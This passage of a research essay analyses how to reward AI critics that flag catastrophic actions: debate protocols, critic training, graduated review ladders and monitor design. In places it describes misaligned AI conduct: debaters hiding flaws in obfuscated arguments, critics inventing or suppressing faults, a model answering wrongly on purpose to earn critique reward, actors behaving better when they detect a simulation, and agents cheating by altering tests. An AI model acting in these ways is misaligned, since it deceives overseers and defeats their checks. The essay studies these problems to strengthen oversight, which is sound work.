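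A flagger can defend a false flag by presenting 1,024 steps that lead from a harmless action to a disaster, and the acting system can't say which step is wrong. In the debates that Barnes and colleagues describe, an argument was accepted if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Under that rule, the judge upholds the false flag and the flagger gets the reward.

The same rule can deter a critic from raising a true flag. Suppose the action is dangerous and the acting system defends it with 1,024 steps. The critic may be certain of the danger, but it can only contest a step at random, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Contesting is then worthwhile only if the penalty is below 1/1,023 of the reward. Even the review penalty of 1/999 is slightly too high, so the critic stays silent.

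Reversing the rule, so that an argument fails whenever the opponent insists it contains a hidden mistake, would also reject true warnings that need long arguments. The judge has trouble telling honest arguments from dishonest ones because any step they check in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost any step they check in a dishonest one. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to reach the right verdict, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

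They also observe that an expert can often be justified in being 90 percent confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. A critic that has learned to recognise danger from many examples may also be unable to write out such an argument, in which case its true flags will look unproven.

The abort protocol described earlier avoids obfuscation because the debater must work through the whole argument in steps a human could judge. This is often impractical because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, the human-readable version can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

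### Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest opponent does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard of comparison.

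Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither she nor the other debater, Bob, knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. She gains very little, and Bob wins if neither can locate a flaw.

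An honest Alice can win if the AI system can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small errors. The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance of being wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

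Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims at each split, because it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

A later protocol by Li and colleagues has stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments. It protects against a false answer to each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Bob works out how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim and picks one at random using those weights, so he doesn't need to know which is false. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, and at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her after d levels.

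With ρ = 4 and five levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so about 3,070 debates would be enough to catch it with 95 percent probability. If each split has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean answering about 9.5 billion questions.

The logic recipe above allows no such reduction. Each of its ten splits has two statements that must both be true, so ρ is 2 and the recipe requires on the order of 1,024 debates, as many as there are statements. If Alice presents all 1,024 statements at once, ρ is 1,024 and she loses immediately if the limit on ρ is any lower. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question human judges and can't examine how they reach their answers.

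Bob may lose almost all of these debates even when he is right, so an overseer who used this protocol for flags would have to judge the whole set together and uphold the flag if Alice lost even one. An honest Alice never loses if the judge makes no mistakes, which Li and colleagues assume. But if the judge gives a wrong answer one time in 1,000, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 3,070 debates about 95 percent of the time. The overseer could have other people recheck the few answers that went against her, but this would remove only random mistakes, not those that most people share.

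Both protocols reject some true arguments for being fragile. Brown-Cohen and Irving's paper describes this as erring on the side of safety, and Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol then gives no answer, so it doesn't endorse a false one. With catastrophe flags, rejecting a fragile argument stops the action if the acting system plays Alice and has to prove that its action is safe, but suppresses a true warning if the flagger plays Alice and has to prove the danger.

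Requiring the acting system to prove safety would block a great deal of harmless work, and that loss is acceptable only for the most dangerous kinds of action. Safety can be much harder to establish than danger. An action is safe only if every part of it is safe, so a safety argument that covers 1,000 parts at once has a ρ of 1,000. If one harmful part is enough to cause the catastrophe and the flagger names it, the conclusion that the action is dangerous is as reliable as that one claim, and ρ is 1. For all but the most dangerous kinds of action, the flagger should therefore carry the burden of proof, which is lightest when it can point to a specific harmful part.

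### Requiring a checkable witness

Marro and colleagues formally require a critic to prove an error by supplying a witness, such as a counterexample or a failed test. A verifier must be able to check the witness by reading only a short excerpt of the answer.

In a test of the idea in mathematics, eight models wrote 352 questions and attempted one another's, producing 2,464 answers. When a critic alleged an error, a panel of other models voted on whether the allegation was correct. People with advanced degrees decided the cases where the panel disagreed, which took about 90 hours of work.

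Marro and colleagues treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. The eight models' critiques agreed with those judgments 88 to 96 percent of the time, although the share of their own answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct ranged from 16 to 99 percent. When GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight, replaced the human judges, the final ranking of the models barely changed. This is encouraging for overseers, whose judges may be less capable than the systems being overseen.

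The critics missed some errors. Nobody had proved either answer wrong in 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, but in 160 of those pairs the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The true number of missed errors is probably higher, since two answers can agree and both be wrong.

Some dangers have obvious witnesses, such as a command that would erase the only backup or a transfer of funds to an unapproved account. For flags like these, s should be high and f low, and a second model can check much of the evidence before a person sees it. But an action can also be dangerous because of how several innocent steps combine, or because of how people will react to it. Marro and colleagues tested their method only in mathematics, and they warn against using it where errors leave no local trace. If the overseer rejected every flag without a witness, s would be zero for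 these dangers. It would do better to accept such flags for the small fee and reserve the full reward for flags with a witness.

Counting the evidence for and against a flag is a poor substitute for having a witness. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* considers a judge who can verify single examples but doesn't know how many each side has. The judge can publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and favour the side that presents the higher-ranked set. If one side has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8, the second side wins only about once in 500 debates. The method works when the side that ought to win has more evidence, but a true catastrophe flag may rest on one decisive fact, set against hundreds of signs that the action is routine.

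### Waiting for evidence and simulating the action

Evidence that a flag was correct sometimes arrives after the verdict. A judge might reject a warning about a software update, and security researchers might confirm the weakness a month later. If the overseer waits a few months before applying the penalty, it can cancel the penalty in such cases. The delay protects flaggers who are right before the evidence is available, but it doesn't help when the flagged action was blocked and left no further evidence to find. It also works poorly in training, because a model needs its rewards long before most real-world consequences appear.

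The overseer can get some of the missing evidence at once by simulating the action on a copy of the system. If the copy loses its data, that is evidence for the flag. A harmless run is harder to interpret, because the copy may lack the outside connections or months of use that the harm requires, and an acting model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would in reality. Such a run refutes the flag if the flag predicted something the simulation would have shown, such as the deletion of a particular file, but otherwise leaves the flag unproven.

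### Planting cases with known answers

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns that an image was artificial only after responding, and the supervisor learns how often the screener misses a threat. An overseer can do the same by planting two kinds of actions among real ones, dangerous actions that a safeguard prevents from running and harmless actions that look alarming.

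The overseer knows the answers in planted cases, so it can base rewards and penalties in those cases on the truth instead of the judge's verdict. If the flagger can't tell which cases are planted, the judge's errors no longer affect the flagger's incentives, and the simple threshold of L/(R + L) applies again. The overseer can also measure s and f by sending the judge flags it already knows to be true or false.

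Measuring f accurately enough to set a review penalty would be difficult. If the judge upholds 2 percent of false flags, a test with 1,000 false flags measures this rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. As shown above, an error of one point can either make flagging everything worthwhile or raise the threshold twelvefold. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 points would take about 300,000 false flags. Rewarding flaggers only for planted cases is more practical.

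Planted cases also distort the flagger's sense of how common danger is. Suppose one in ten training cases is dangerous, but only one in 100,000 real actions is. If the flagger correctly gives a training case a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, the same evidence about a real action implies a chance of only 0.009 percent, which is too low to justify a review in the earlier example. The overseer has to correct for this, which requires estimating how often real catastrophes would occur.

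A more serious limit is that people can plant only the dangers they can imagine. A high score on planted cases is weak evidence that the flagger will recognize a new kind of danger, and the judge is likely to be weakest there too. The flagger may also learn to spot planted cases by some artificial feature and be careful only with those. The overseer can check for this by comparing how often the flagger objects to planted harmless actions and to similar real ones. If the two rates differ widely, the flagger can probably tell planted actions from real ones, and its record on planted cases doesn't show how it treats real actions.

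## Training AI critics not to invent faults

The experiments most similar to penalizing false warnings of catastrophe involve AI critics that look for errors in code and mathematical proofs, where an expert can usually determine whether a reported fault exists. Training can make these critics invent fewer faults. Most of the experiments don't report how many real faults the trained critic still finds, so it's unclear whether training also suppressed correct reports.

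### Bugs caught and bugs invented

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, with instructions to favour those that were accurate, comprehensive and free of nitpicks. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as CriticGPT's reward. An invented bug therefore lowered the reward only to the extent that it lowered a contractor's overall opinion of the critique.

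CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

Training moved CriticGPT along this trade-off. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than the standard ChatGPT but could also be less thorough, which looks like suppression. But the standard ChatGPT had received much more training. CriticGPT made more accurate claims and was better at finding bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

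McAleese and colleagues could also adjust the trade-off after training. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest predicted ranking plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more spurious claims. They did not know which bonus was best, because to find out they would have had to train a separate coding model on the critiques from each setting. An overseer of catastrophe flags could use the same method to make a critic less cautious without retraining it.

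One test of CriticGPT resembles a search for rare dangers. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless, and other contractors rechecked the examples in which it reported a problem. In 24 percent of those cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" examples without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. About three quarters of the warnings led to nothing serious, but contractors found serious problems about four times as often in the examples CriticGPT flagged as in those they rechecked without a critique.

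### Checking each fault the critic names

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explicitly based part of a critic's reward on whether the faults it named existed. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model they call a verifier to read a proof, describe any faults and score it. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. They collected 17,503 mathematics contest problems, had another model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs.

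At first the verifier's reward was

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the experts and the verifier both gave a proof 0, the verifier received full reward even if every fault it described was imaginary.

To close this gap, mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used the grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It gives an analysis 0 if all the faults named are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If none are wrong, the analysis gets 1, or 0.5 if it misdescribes something or its score doesn't match its findings. This grade, R_meta, then entered the verifier's reward:

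R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the terms are multiplied, a verifier that gives the right score but invents every fault now earns nothing.

On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. Each analysis gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the share that fell short of full marks dropped from between 15 and 30 percent to between 4 and 8 percent.

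The meta-verifier that supplied these grades had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and found that random grading errors mostly slow training, while errors a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one study it cites, a model trained against a weak judge came to answer "Thought Process:" 94 percent of the time. DeepSeek seems to have avoided such a crude failure, since score accuracy held. Shao and colleagues also report that labels produced by repeated verification and meta-verification agreed well with experts, but they give no figure.

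### How the check can suppress real faults

Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that finds no faults "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. A verifier can therefore raise its average grade by naming fewer faults. Missed faults still lower R_score, and score accuracy held steady, which limits how much the verifier can have done this. But a verifier that missed more flawed proofs and wrongly condemned fewer sound ones could have the same overall accuracy. Shao and colleagues don't report the share of real faults found before and after the change, so their results can't show whether the new reward led the verifier to report fewer of them.

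The formula shows where suppression is most likely. Suppose a proof is either flawless or fatally flawed, and the verifier gives a probability p that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the verifier has a chance g of naming the right fault. Passing the proof earns 1 − p on average. Condemning it earned p under the original reward but earns pg under the new one, so condemning it now pays when

p > 1/(1 + g).

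A verifier that can always locate the fault still condemns a proof when it is more than 50 percent sure the proof is flawed. One that names the right fault only half the time needs to be 67 percent sure. The threshold never rises above that in theory, because the verifier can also give the proof 0 without naming any fault and earn half marks from the meta-verifier. The higher threshold means the verifier reports fewer of the faults it suspects but cannot locate, including the hidden flaws in obfuscated arguments.

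The reward also discourages a second warning. A verifier that is sure of one fatal fault already expects the full reward. If it also reports a fault it is less sure of, it gains nothing if the second report is right and loses half the reward if it is wrong. This does little harm in grading a proof, because one fatal fault is enough to determine the score. But if an action has two dangers, the overseer might fix the one the critic reported and approve the action with the other still present. A catastrophe critic should therefore receive a separate reward for each danger it reports.

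### The claim that invented faults fell from 19 to 4 percent

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports a larger improvement from the same idea. CAPE is a method developed at the company Superficial Labs for training models to meet written requirements, and it uses the same three-part reward as DeepSeek. Ball reports that its verifiers "hallucinate issues 19% of the time" without meta-verification and 4 percent of the time with it.

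Ball gives no test set or sample size for these percentages, and doesn't explain who decided that an issue was imaginary or whether the percentages refer to issues or to whole reviews. He describes three uses of the meta-verifier: contributing to the reward, removing or reducing the weight of training examples with invented issues, and deleting doubtful issues from finished reviews. The 4 percent could come from any of these or from all three together.

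The missing figure for real faults is especially important for the third use. Suppose the verifier flags 1,000 issues, of which 190 are invented. A filter that keeps 729 of the 810 real issues and 30 of the invented ones cuts the invented share to 4 percent and loses a tenth of the real faults. A filter that keeps 405 real issues and 17 invented ones reaches the same share but loses half of the real faults. Ball's figures are consistent with either filter.

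Ball has not released the trained models or the full training data, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Until someone repeats the measurement, his claim adds little to DeepSeek's evidence. He recommends human review for high-stakes judgements that depend on a learned verifier.

### Changing the price of a false alarm

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to varying the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were right. A correct verdict earned a reward of 0.7 and a wrong one earned nothing. They then made it more rewarding either to reject wrong answers or to pass right ones.

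A critic that raises a false alarm forfeits the reward *a* for passing a right answer, so *a* acts as the penalty *L* in the earlier threshold formula. The reward *b* for rejecting a wrong answer acts as *R*.

| Reward for passing a right answer (a) | Reward for rejecting a wrong answer (b) | Threshold for rejecting | Wrong answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 43 percent | fewer |
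| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50 percent | baseline |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 57 percent | more |

The last column follows from what Yang and colleagues report about precision and recall, which appear to refer to the answers the critic passed. When they raised the reward for passing right answers, the critic passed a larger share of the right answers, but a smaller share of what it passed was right. On a fixed set of answers, more wrong ones must also have got through. This is suppression, and it appeared after the threshold moved by only seven percentage points. Their text gives the direction of the change but not its size. The reward also depended only on the verdict, so a critic could reject a wrong answer for an imaginary reason without penalty.

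In a separate test, Yang and colleagues addressed this by letting the model revise its answer after each critique. A right revised answer earned the critic a bonus of 0.7 if it had called the original wrong, or 0.1 if it had called the original right. By this formula, a critic that calls a right answer wrong loses 0.1 if the model keeps the right answer, but 0.8 if the false alarm leads the model to a wrong one. The penalty therefore depends on the harm the false alarm does, as an overseer should want. Critiquing improved overall, but Yang and colleagues don't report invented and missed faults separately.

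A third result suggests that a critic may create faults in order to report them. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the critiques and let the model keep supplying new answers to criticise, the model seemed to give wrong answers on purpose and then mark everything wrong. DeepSeek avoids this by rewarding both steps when a model writes a proof and then assesses it. The proof accounts for 76 percent of the reward and the self-assessment for 24 percent. A model that admits its proof is worthless receives 0.24, while one that recognises its own correct proof receives 1, so writing a bad proof on purpose lowers the reward. An overseer that rewards a model for flagging its own dangerous actions should reward it more for acting safely.

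A penalty for silence can also be too strong. *ReCrit* (2026) varied the penalty a model received for keeping a wrong answer after criticism. A mild penalty led to more corrections, but a strong one made the model change answers even when the criticism did not justify a change. The study did not test how readily a model raises an alarm.

### Real vulnerabilities removed as false alarms

*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) reports how many real software vulnerabilities were suppressed as false alarms. An AI agent wrote programs that scan code for vulnerabilities, and an AI critic told it which findings looked like false alarms and which vulnerabilities it seemed to have missed. After the agent revised its programs, 665 of the supposed false alarms no longer appeared, but 97 of them (about 15 percent) were real vulnerabilities.

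The complaints about false alarms still helped by the usual measure, F1, which combines the share of findings that are real with the share of real vulnerabilities found. The researchers put the probability that removing these complaints lowers F1 at 93 percent. An overseer for whom one missed catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 reviews would judge the same figures very differently, because removing 568 false alarms saves only 568 reviews, while 97 missed catastrophes are as bad as 97,000 reviews. The agent was repairing scanners and had no penalty in its own reward, so the 15 percent does not estimate what a penalty would do to an AI critic.

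### Looking for missed faults as well

Later projects have copied DeepSeek's check, including its inability to catch missed faults. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the check to models that judge images. The verifier has to give a reason only when it rejects an image, so the meta-verifier has nothing to examine when the verifier overlooks a fault.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model review each step of a mathematical solution, criticise its own review for both missed and false mistakes, and merge the two. They then trained smaller critics on the merged reviews. When they added this self-critique to a majority vote among 16 reviews, one type of critic improved from 66.6 to 66.9 and another fell from 65.0 to 63.7. A majority vote on each step did better, at 67.5 and 65.7. These scores are also a form of F1, here combining accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy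 on sound ones.

Such scores alone can't reveal suppression. A critic that finds the first error in 90 percent of flawed solutions and clears 54 percent of sound ones scores 67.5. A critic that finds the first error in 54 percent and clears 90 percent gets the same score, although it misses the first error almost five times as often.

Running the critic several times can also recover missed faults. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a verifier with a meta-verification reward and accepted a proof only if all eight separate reviews accepted it. If each review had a 30 percent chance of spotting a fault, eight independent reviews would catch it 94 percent of the time. But if each also had a 4 percent chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof, together they would reject 28 percent of sound proofs.

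Shao and colleagues reduce that problem by running several meta-verifications on each analysis that reports a fault and keeping it only if most of them agree. This may suit catastrophe flags better than a heavy penalty, because the critics can report weak suspicions while the later check protects the reviewers from false warnings. It works less well if the reviews tend to miss the same things. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes. If the eight reviews above were worth only two independent ones, they would catch the fault 51 percent of the time.

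Measuring suppression directly would require test cases where experts have already marked the faults. *FindTheFlaws* includes such cases in medicine, science, mathematics, coding and the constructed language Lojban. It notes that most oversight research checks whether a judge reached the right verdict, and much less often whether the judge found the real error. Researchers could train the same critic separately under several penalties and count how many of the marked errors each version still finds.

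### From proofs and code to catastrophes

A mathematician can usually decide whether a gap in a proof exists, and a programmer can run the code to check for a reported bug. But a meta-verifier for catastrophe flags would often have to judge a prediction that nobody can test safely. DeepSeek's grading has no category for a fault whose existence is uncertain, so a meta-verifier that didn't recognise a real danger would probably treat it as invented.

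Faults are also common in these experiments. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained inserted bugs, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. Yang and colleagues trained their critics on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Catastrophic actions are far rarer in the earlier example, at 10 in 1,000,000. A critic that invents a fault in 4 percent of sound cases would raise about 40,000 false flags there.

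Balancing the training set seems to help. When wrong answers outnumbered right ones, the critics in Yang and colleagues' experiment gave correct verdicts 74.9 percent of the time. Increasing the reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind raised this to 77.4 percent, and choosing equal numbers of each raised it to 78.6 percent. If one action in 100,000 were catastrophic, their formula for adjusting the rewards would give a reward of 35,000 for catching a catastrophe and 0.35 for passing a safe action. A gap that large could make training unstable, which is another reason to plant dangerous cases.

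The largest difference is the penalty for missing a fault. DeepSeek's reward penalizes passing a fatally flawed proof as much as condemning a flawless one, so the verifier should not report any fault to which it assigns a probability below 50 percent. For the earlier review threshold of 0.1 percent, the reward for catching a catastrophe would have to be 999 times the reward for passing a safe action, whereas the largest ratio that Yang and colleagues tried was 4 to 3.

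## Graduated review in place of a veto

Under a veto, a single flag stops an action, however weak the evidence. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested a similar rule on language-model agents competing in three simulated settings: advertising on social media, running chatbot services and fishing a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and one report immediately removed the accused agent. In the main test, half of the agents were models fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting.

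In the social media and chatbot settings, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones. In the fishing setting their reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest, since an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone. Another model judged which reports were false, and it tended to miss violations, so some of the reports it judged false may have been true. Rules were harder to abuse when they tracked each agent's reliability and punished repeated false reports more heavily. When matched on how often they removed badly behaved agents, the best of these rules removed well-behaved ones half as often.

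Those rules still act on the reporter. The overseer can also change what a report does, so that a false one achieves less.

### The steps of the ladder

In graduated review, a flag starts a series of checks and blocks the action only if it survives all of them. The table shows one version, for actions that can safely wait a day. The costs and time limits are illustrative.

| Step | What enters | Who decides | Cost | Time limit | If time runs out |
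|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | Every flag | Nobody; software logs the flag and holds the action | Almost nothing | 1 second | The action stays on hold |
| Recheck automatically | Every recorded flag | Fixed tests and a fresh copy of the flagger | Seconds of computing | 1 minute | The flag moves up |
| Ask a second critic | Flags that pass the recheck | A different model | Minutes of computing | 10 minutes | The flag moves up |
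| Pause for human review | Flags that pass both checks | A trained reviewer | Ten minutes of work, plus the delay | 1 day | Another reviewer takes over and the pause continues |
| Block | Flags the reviewer upholds | The overseer, who can hear an appeal | The value of the action | None | The block stands |

The recheck uses software to verify what it can, such as whether a backup exists, and runs a fresh copy of the flagger to check whether it flags the same danger. The second critic should be a different model, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. This critic reviews the flagger's evidence and the acting system's reply. The human reviewer sees the same material, plus the reasons from both earlier steps for passing the flag on.

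During the automated steps, a missed deadline moves the flag up to the next step, because a crashed checker is no evidence that the action is safe. The choice is harder at the human step, because people can exploit either default by keeping the reviewers busy until the day runs out. They could get a dangerous action through if the default is to proceed, or obstruct an action if the default is to hold. The table supports holding, which is right when the harm would be irreversible and the delay would do little damage.

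Graduated review works only if the software that carries out actions also enforces the hold. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the action.

### Nine true flags and 10,000 false ones

The base-rate example had 9 true and 10,000 false flags. Suppose the recheck passes 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones, and the second critic passes 95 percent of the remaining true flags and 10 percent of the remaining false ones.

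| | True flags | False flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| After the recheck | 8.1 | 500 | about 508 |
| After the second critic | 7.7 | 50 | about 58 |

At ten minutes each, human reviews take less than ten hours in total, down from nearly 1,700. About one flag in seven or eight is now true, up from one in 1,112. Most flagged actions wait no more than a minute.

But the screening also discards 1.3 of the nine true warnings. The flagger raised them without penalty, yet no human read them. This is suppression too, and it is harder to notice than a flagger's silence because the system appears to have dealt with the warning.

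Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the step. The recheck saves about 9,500 reviews and loses 0.9 true flags, or roughly 10,600 reviews saved for each true flag lost. The second critic saves 450 reviews and loses 0.4 true flags, or about 1,100 for each. If preventing a catastrophe is worth 5,000 reviews, the overseer should keep the recheck and drop the second critic, provided it has the 85 hours needed to read 508 flags. Alternatively, the overseer could use the second critic only to decide which flags humans read first.

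These pass rates may be hard to achieve. The false flags that reach the second critic have already passed the recheck, so they are likely to be the most convincing. An overseer who tested the critic on ordinary false flags would probably overestimate its accuracy. If it passed half of the 500 false flags instead of a tenth, humans would see 258 flags.

Reading a sample of the discarded flags won't reveal much either. Only about one in 7,600 is true, so a reviewer who checked 100 of them would almost certainly find no true ones. Planted cases are a more practical way to measure how many true flags each step loses. The log is still useful because the overseer can reopen a discarded flag if a second critic later raises the same danger or new evidence appears.

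Screening also weakens penalties. If only a human can reject a flag and impose the penalty, one false flag in 200 incurs it, while 85.5 percent of true flags reach a human and earn the reward. To keep the flagging threshold at 0.1 percent, the overseer would have to raise the penalty from about 0.1 percent of the reward to about 17 percent, assuming the human is always right.

### Choosing a model to do the screening

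A model that screens flags has to decide when it is sure enough to settle a case without a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied a closely related decision. They had eight language models predict human choices, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate it to a person. The best rule is the same as the earlier threshold for a review. The model should escalate when the chance of being wrong is above c/D, where c is the loss from escalating and D is the loss from a wrong action.

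When the models were told how accurate a simple statistical rule was in each case, they differed widely in how much accuracy they required before acting rather than escalating. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at about 53 percent accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, reached that point at 91 percent. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards escalating at any accuracy. Neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold, so an overseer who replaces the second critic with a newer version may unintentionally change the number of flags that reach humans.

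Instructions helped only partly. When a mistake was four times as costly as escalating, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0 percent of the time if the prompt omitted the costs and 63.9 percent if it stated them. Adding extended reasoning to the stated costs raised this to 78.8 percent. After fine-tuning on worked calculations of expected cost, the model was right almost every time, even on a kind of decision that was not in its training. But these prompts stated the accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that figure, the model used a made-up one and about 84 percent of its choices were correct. A second critic would have to make its own estimate of the danger, and the highest cost ratio in the training was 50, far below the 1,000 assumed here for catastrophes.

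### Ladders in factories and cockpits

Toyota has used a simple form of graduated review on its assembly lines for decades. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord beside the line, which lights a sign and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of that worker's station, usually within about a minute. It then stops automatically unless the leader has solved the problem and a second pull has cancelled the call.

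The worker needs to be sure only that the problem deserves a leader's attention, not that it justifies stopping the line. If the leader is late or distracted and does nothing, the fault still doesn't get through. The arrangement works partly because the leader is close by and can see the fault, but someone reviewing a catastrophe flag may need hours to understand it.

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, has two levels of alert. The first, a traffic advisory, comes roughly 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. The pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they don't change course on this alert alone. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, with an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots are expected to follow it even if an air traffic controller has told them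 to do something else.

A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 showed why pilots need a clear rule about which instruction to follow. One crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The other crew was following its own TCAS instruction to descend, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

At the second level, TCAS leaves no time for review by a controller. This is tolerable because an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet rarely hurts anyone. An overseer of AI systems could likewise let software impose a short, reversible hold without human approval, but leave permanent blocks to people.

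### Limiting an action instead of blocking it

So far, the ladder ends with the action either going ahead or not. In the last example of their September 2026 paper on mechanism design, Bergemann and colleagues examine what a monitor can achieve with finer control. A strong AI system acts, and a weaker one, which may itself be biased, monitors it.

The right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The actor can see θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The monitor can't see θ but knows b, perhaps from reading the actor's reasoning. It has its own bias, w, and prefers θ + w. The human prefers θ, and their loss is the squared distance between θ and the action taken.

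Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers the human could give the monitor. The monitor can approve or reject the actor's choice, and a rejection replaces that choice with a fixed action of 1/2. It can set a range of permitted actions and let the actor choose within it. Or it can set a schedule that rewards the actor more for some actions than for others.

With an unbiased monitor, finer control reduces the human's loss. If the actor's bias is 0.3, a monitor that can only veto rejects the actor, and the human loses 0.083 on average. A monitor that can set a range forbids actions above 0.7, which reduces the loss to 0.054. A monitor that sets rewards can cancel the actor's bias, so the human loses nothing.

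When the monitor is biased, the ranking depends on how often the actor is biased. The table applies the formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

| What the monitor can do | Human's loss if the actor is unbiased | Human's loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set a permitted range | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In the first row, the monitor approves even the biased actor because it is biased in the same direction, although the human would be slightly better off with a rejection. In the last row, the monitor uses rewards to impose its own preference, which makes an unbiased actor worse. If the chance that the actor is biased is below about 9 percent, the human does best with simple approval. Between 9 and 12 percent a permitted range is best, and above 12 percent the monitor should set the rewards. The human should give a monitor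 less control if it is more biased.

The human can do better still by restricting which reward schedules the monitor may choose from. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu that leads to the right action every time, as long as the human knows an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If the monitor misreports the actor's bias, the schedule it chooses sometimes tempts the actor into an extreme action that the monitor strongly dislikes, so the monitor reports honestly.

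That solution would be a poor fit for catastrophe flags, because the threat works only if the actor is free to take the extreme action. In the model, an honest monitor never triggers that action, but one that honestly underestimated the actor's bias by 0.05 would trigger it about 5 percent of the time.

The permitted range is more useful here. An overseer who is unsure about a flag could let an agent delete only files that have backups, or transfer no more than a set amount, while the review continues. The example doesn't show how much this would help in practice. It assumes that the monitor knows the actor's bias exactly, that rewards are free and that losses grow smoothly with distance. But a catastrophe may begin abruptly at a point nobody has identified.

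### Giving AI agents a way to report

Graduated review is useful only if agents report what they find. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested this with eight recent models on nine programming problems. Each problem had either faulty test data or a faulty checker that could reject correct answers. The agents could cheat by writing in the expected answers or altering the tests. Some also had a tool for reporting the fault to a human reviewer, a written policy against cheating, or both.

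| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6 percent |
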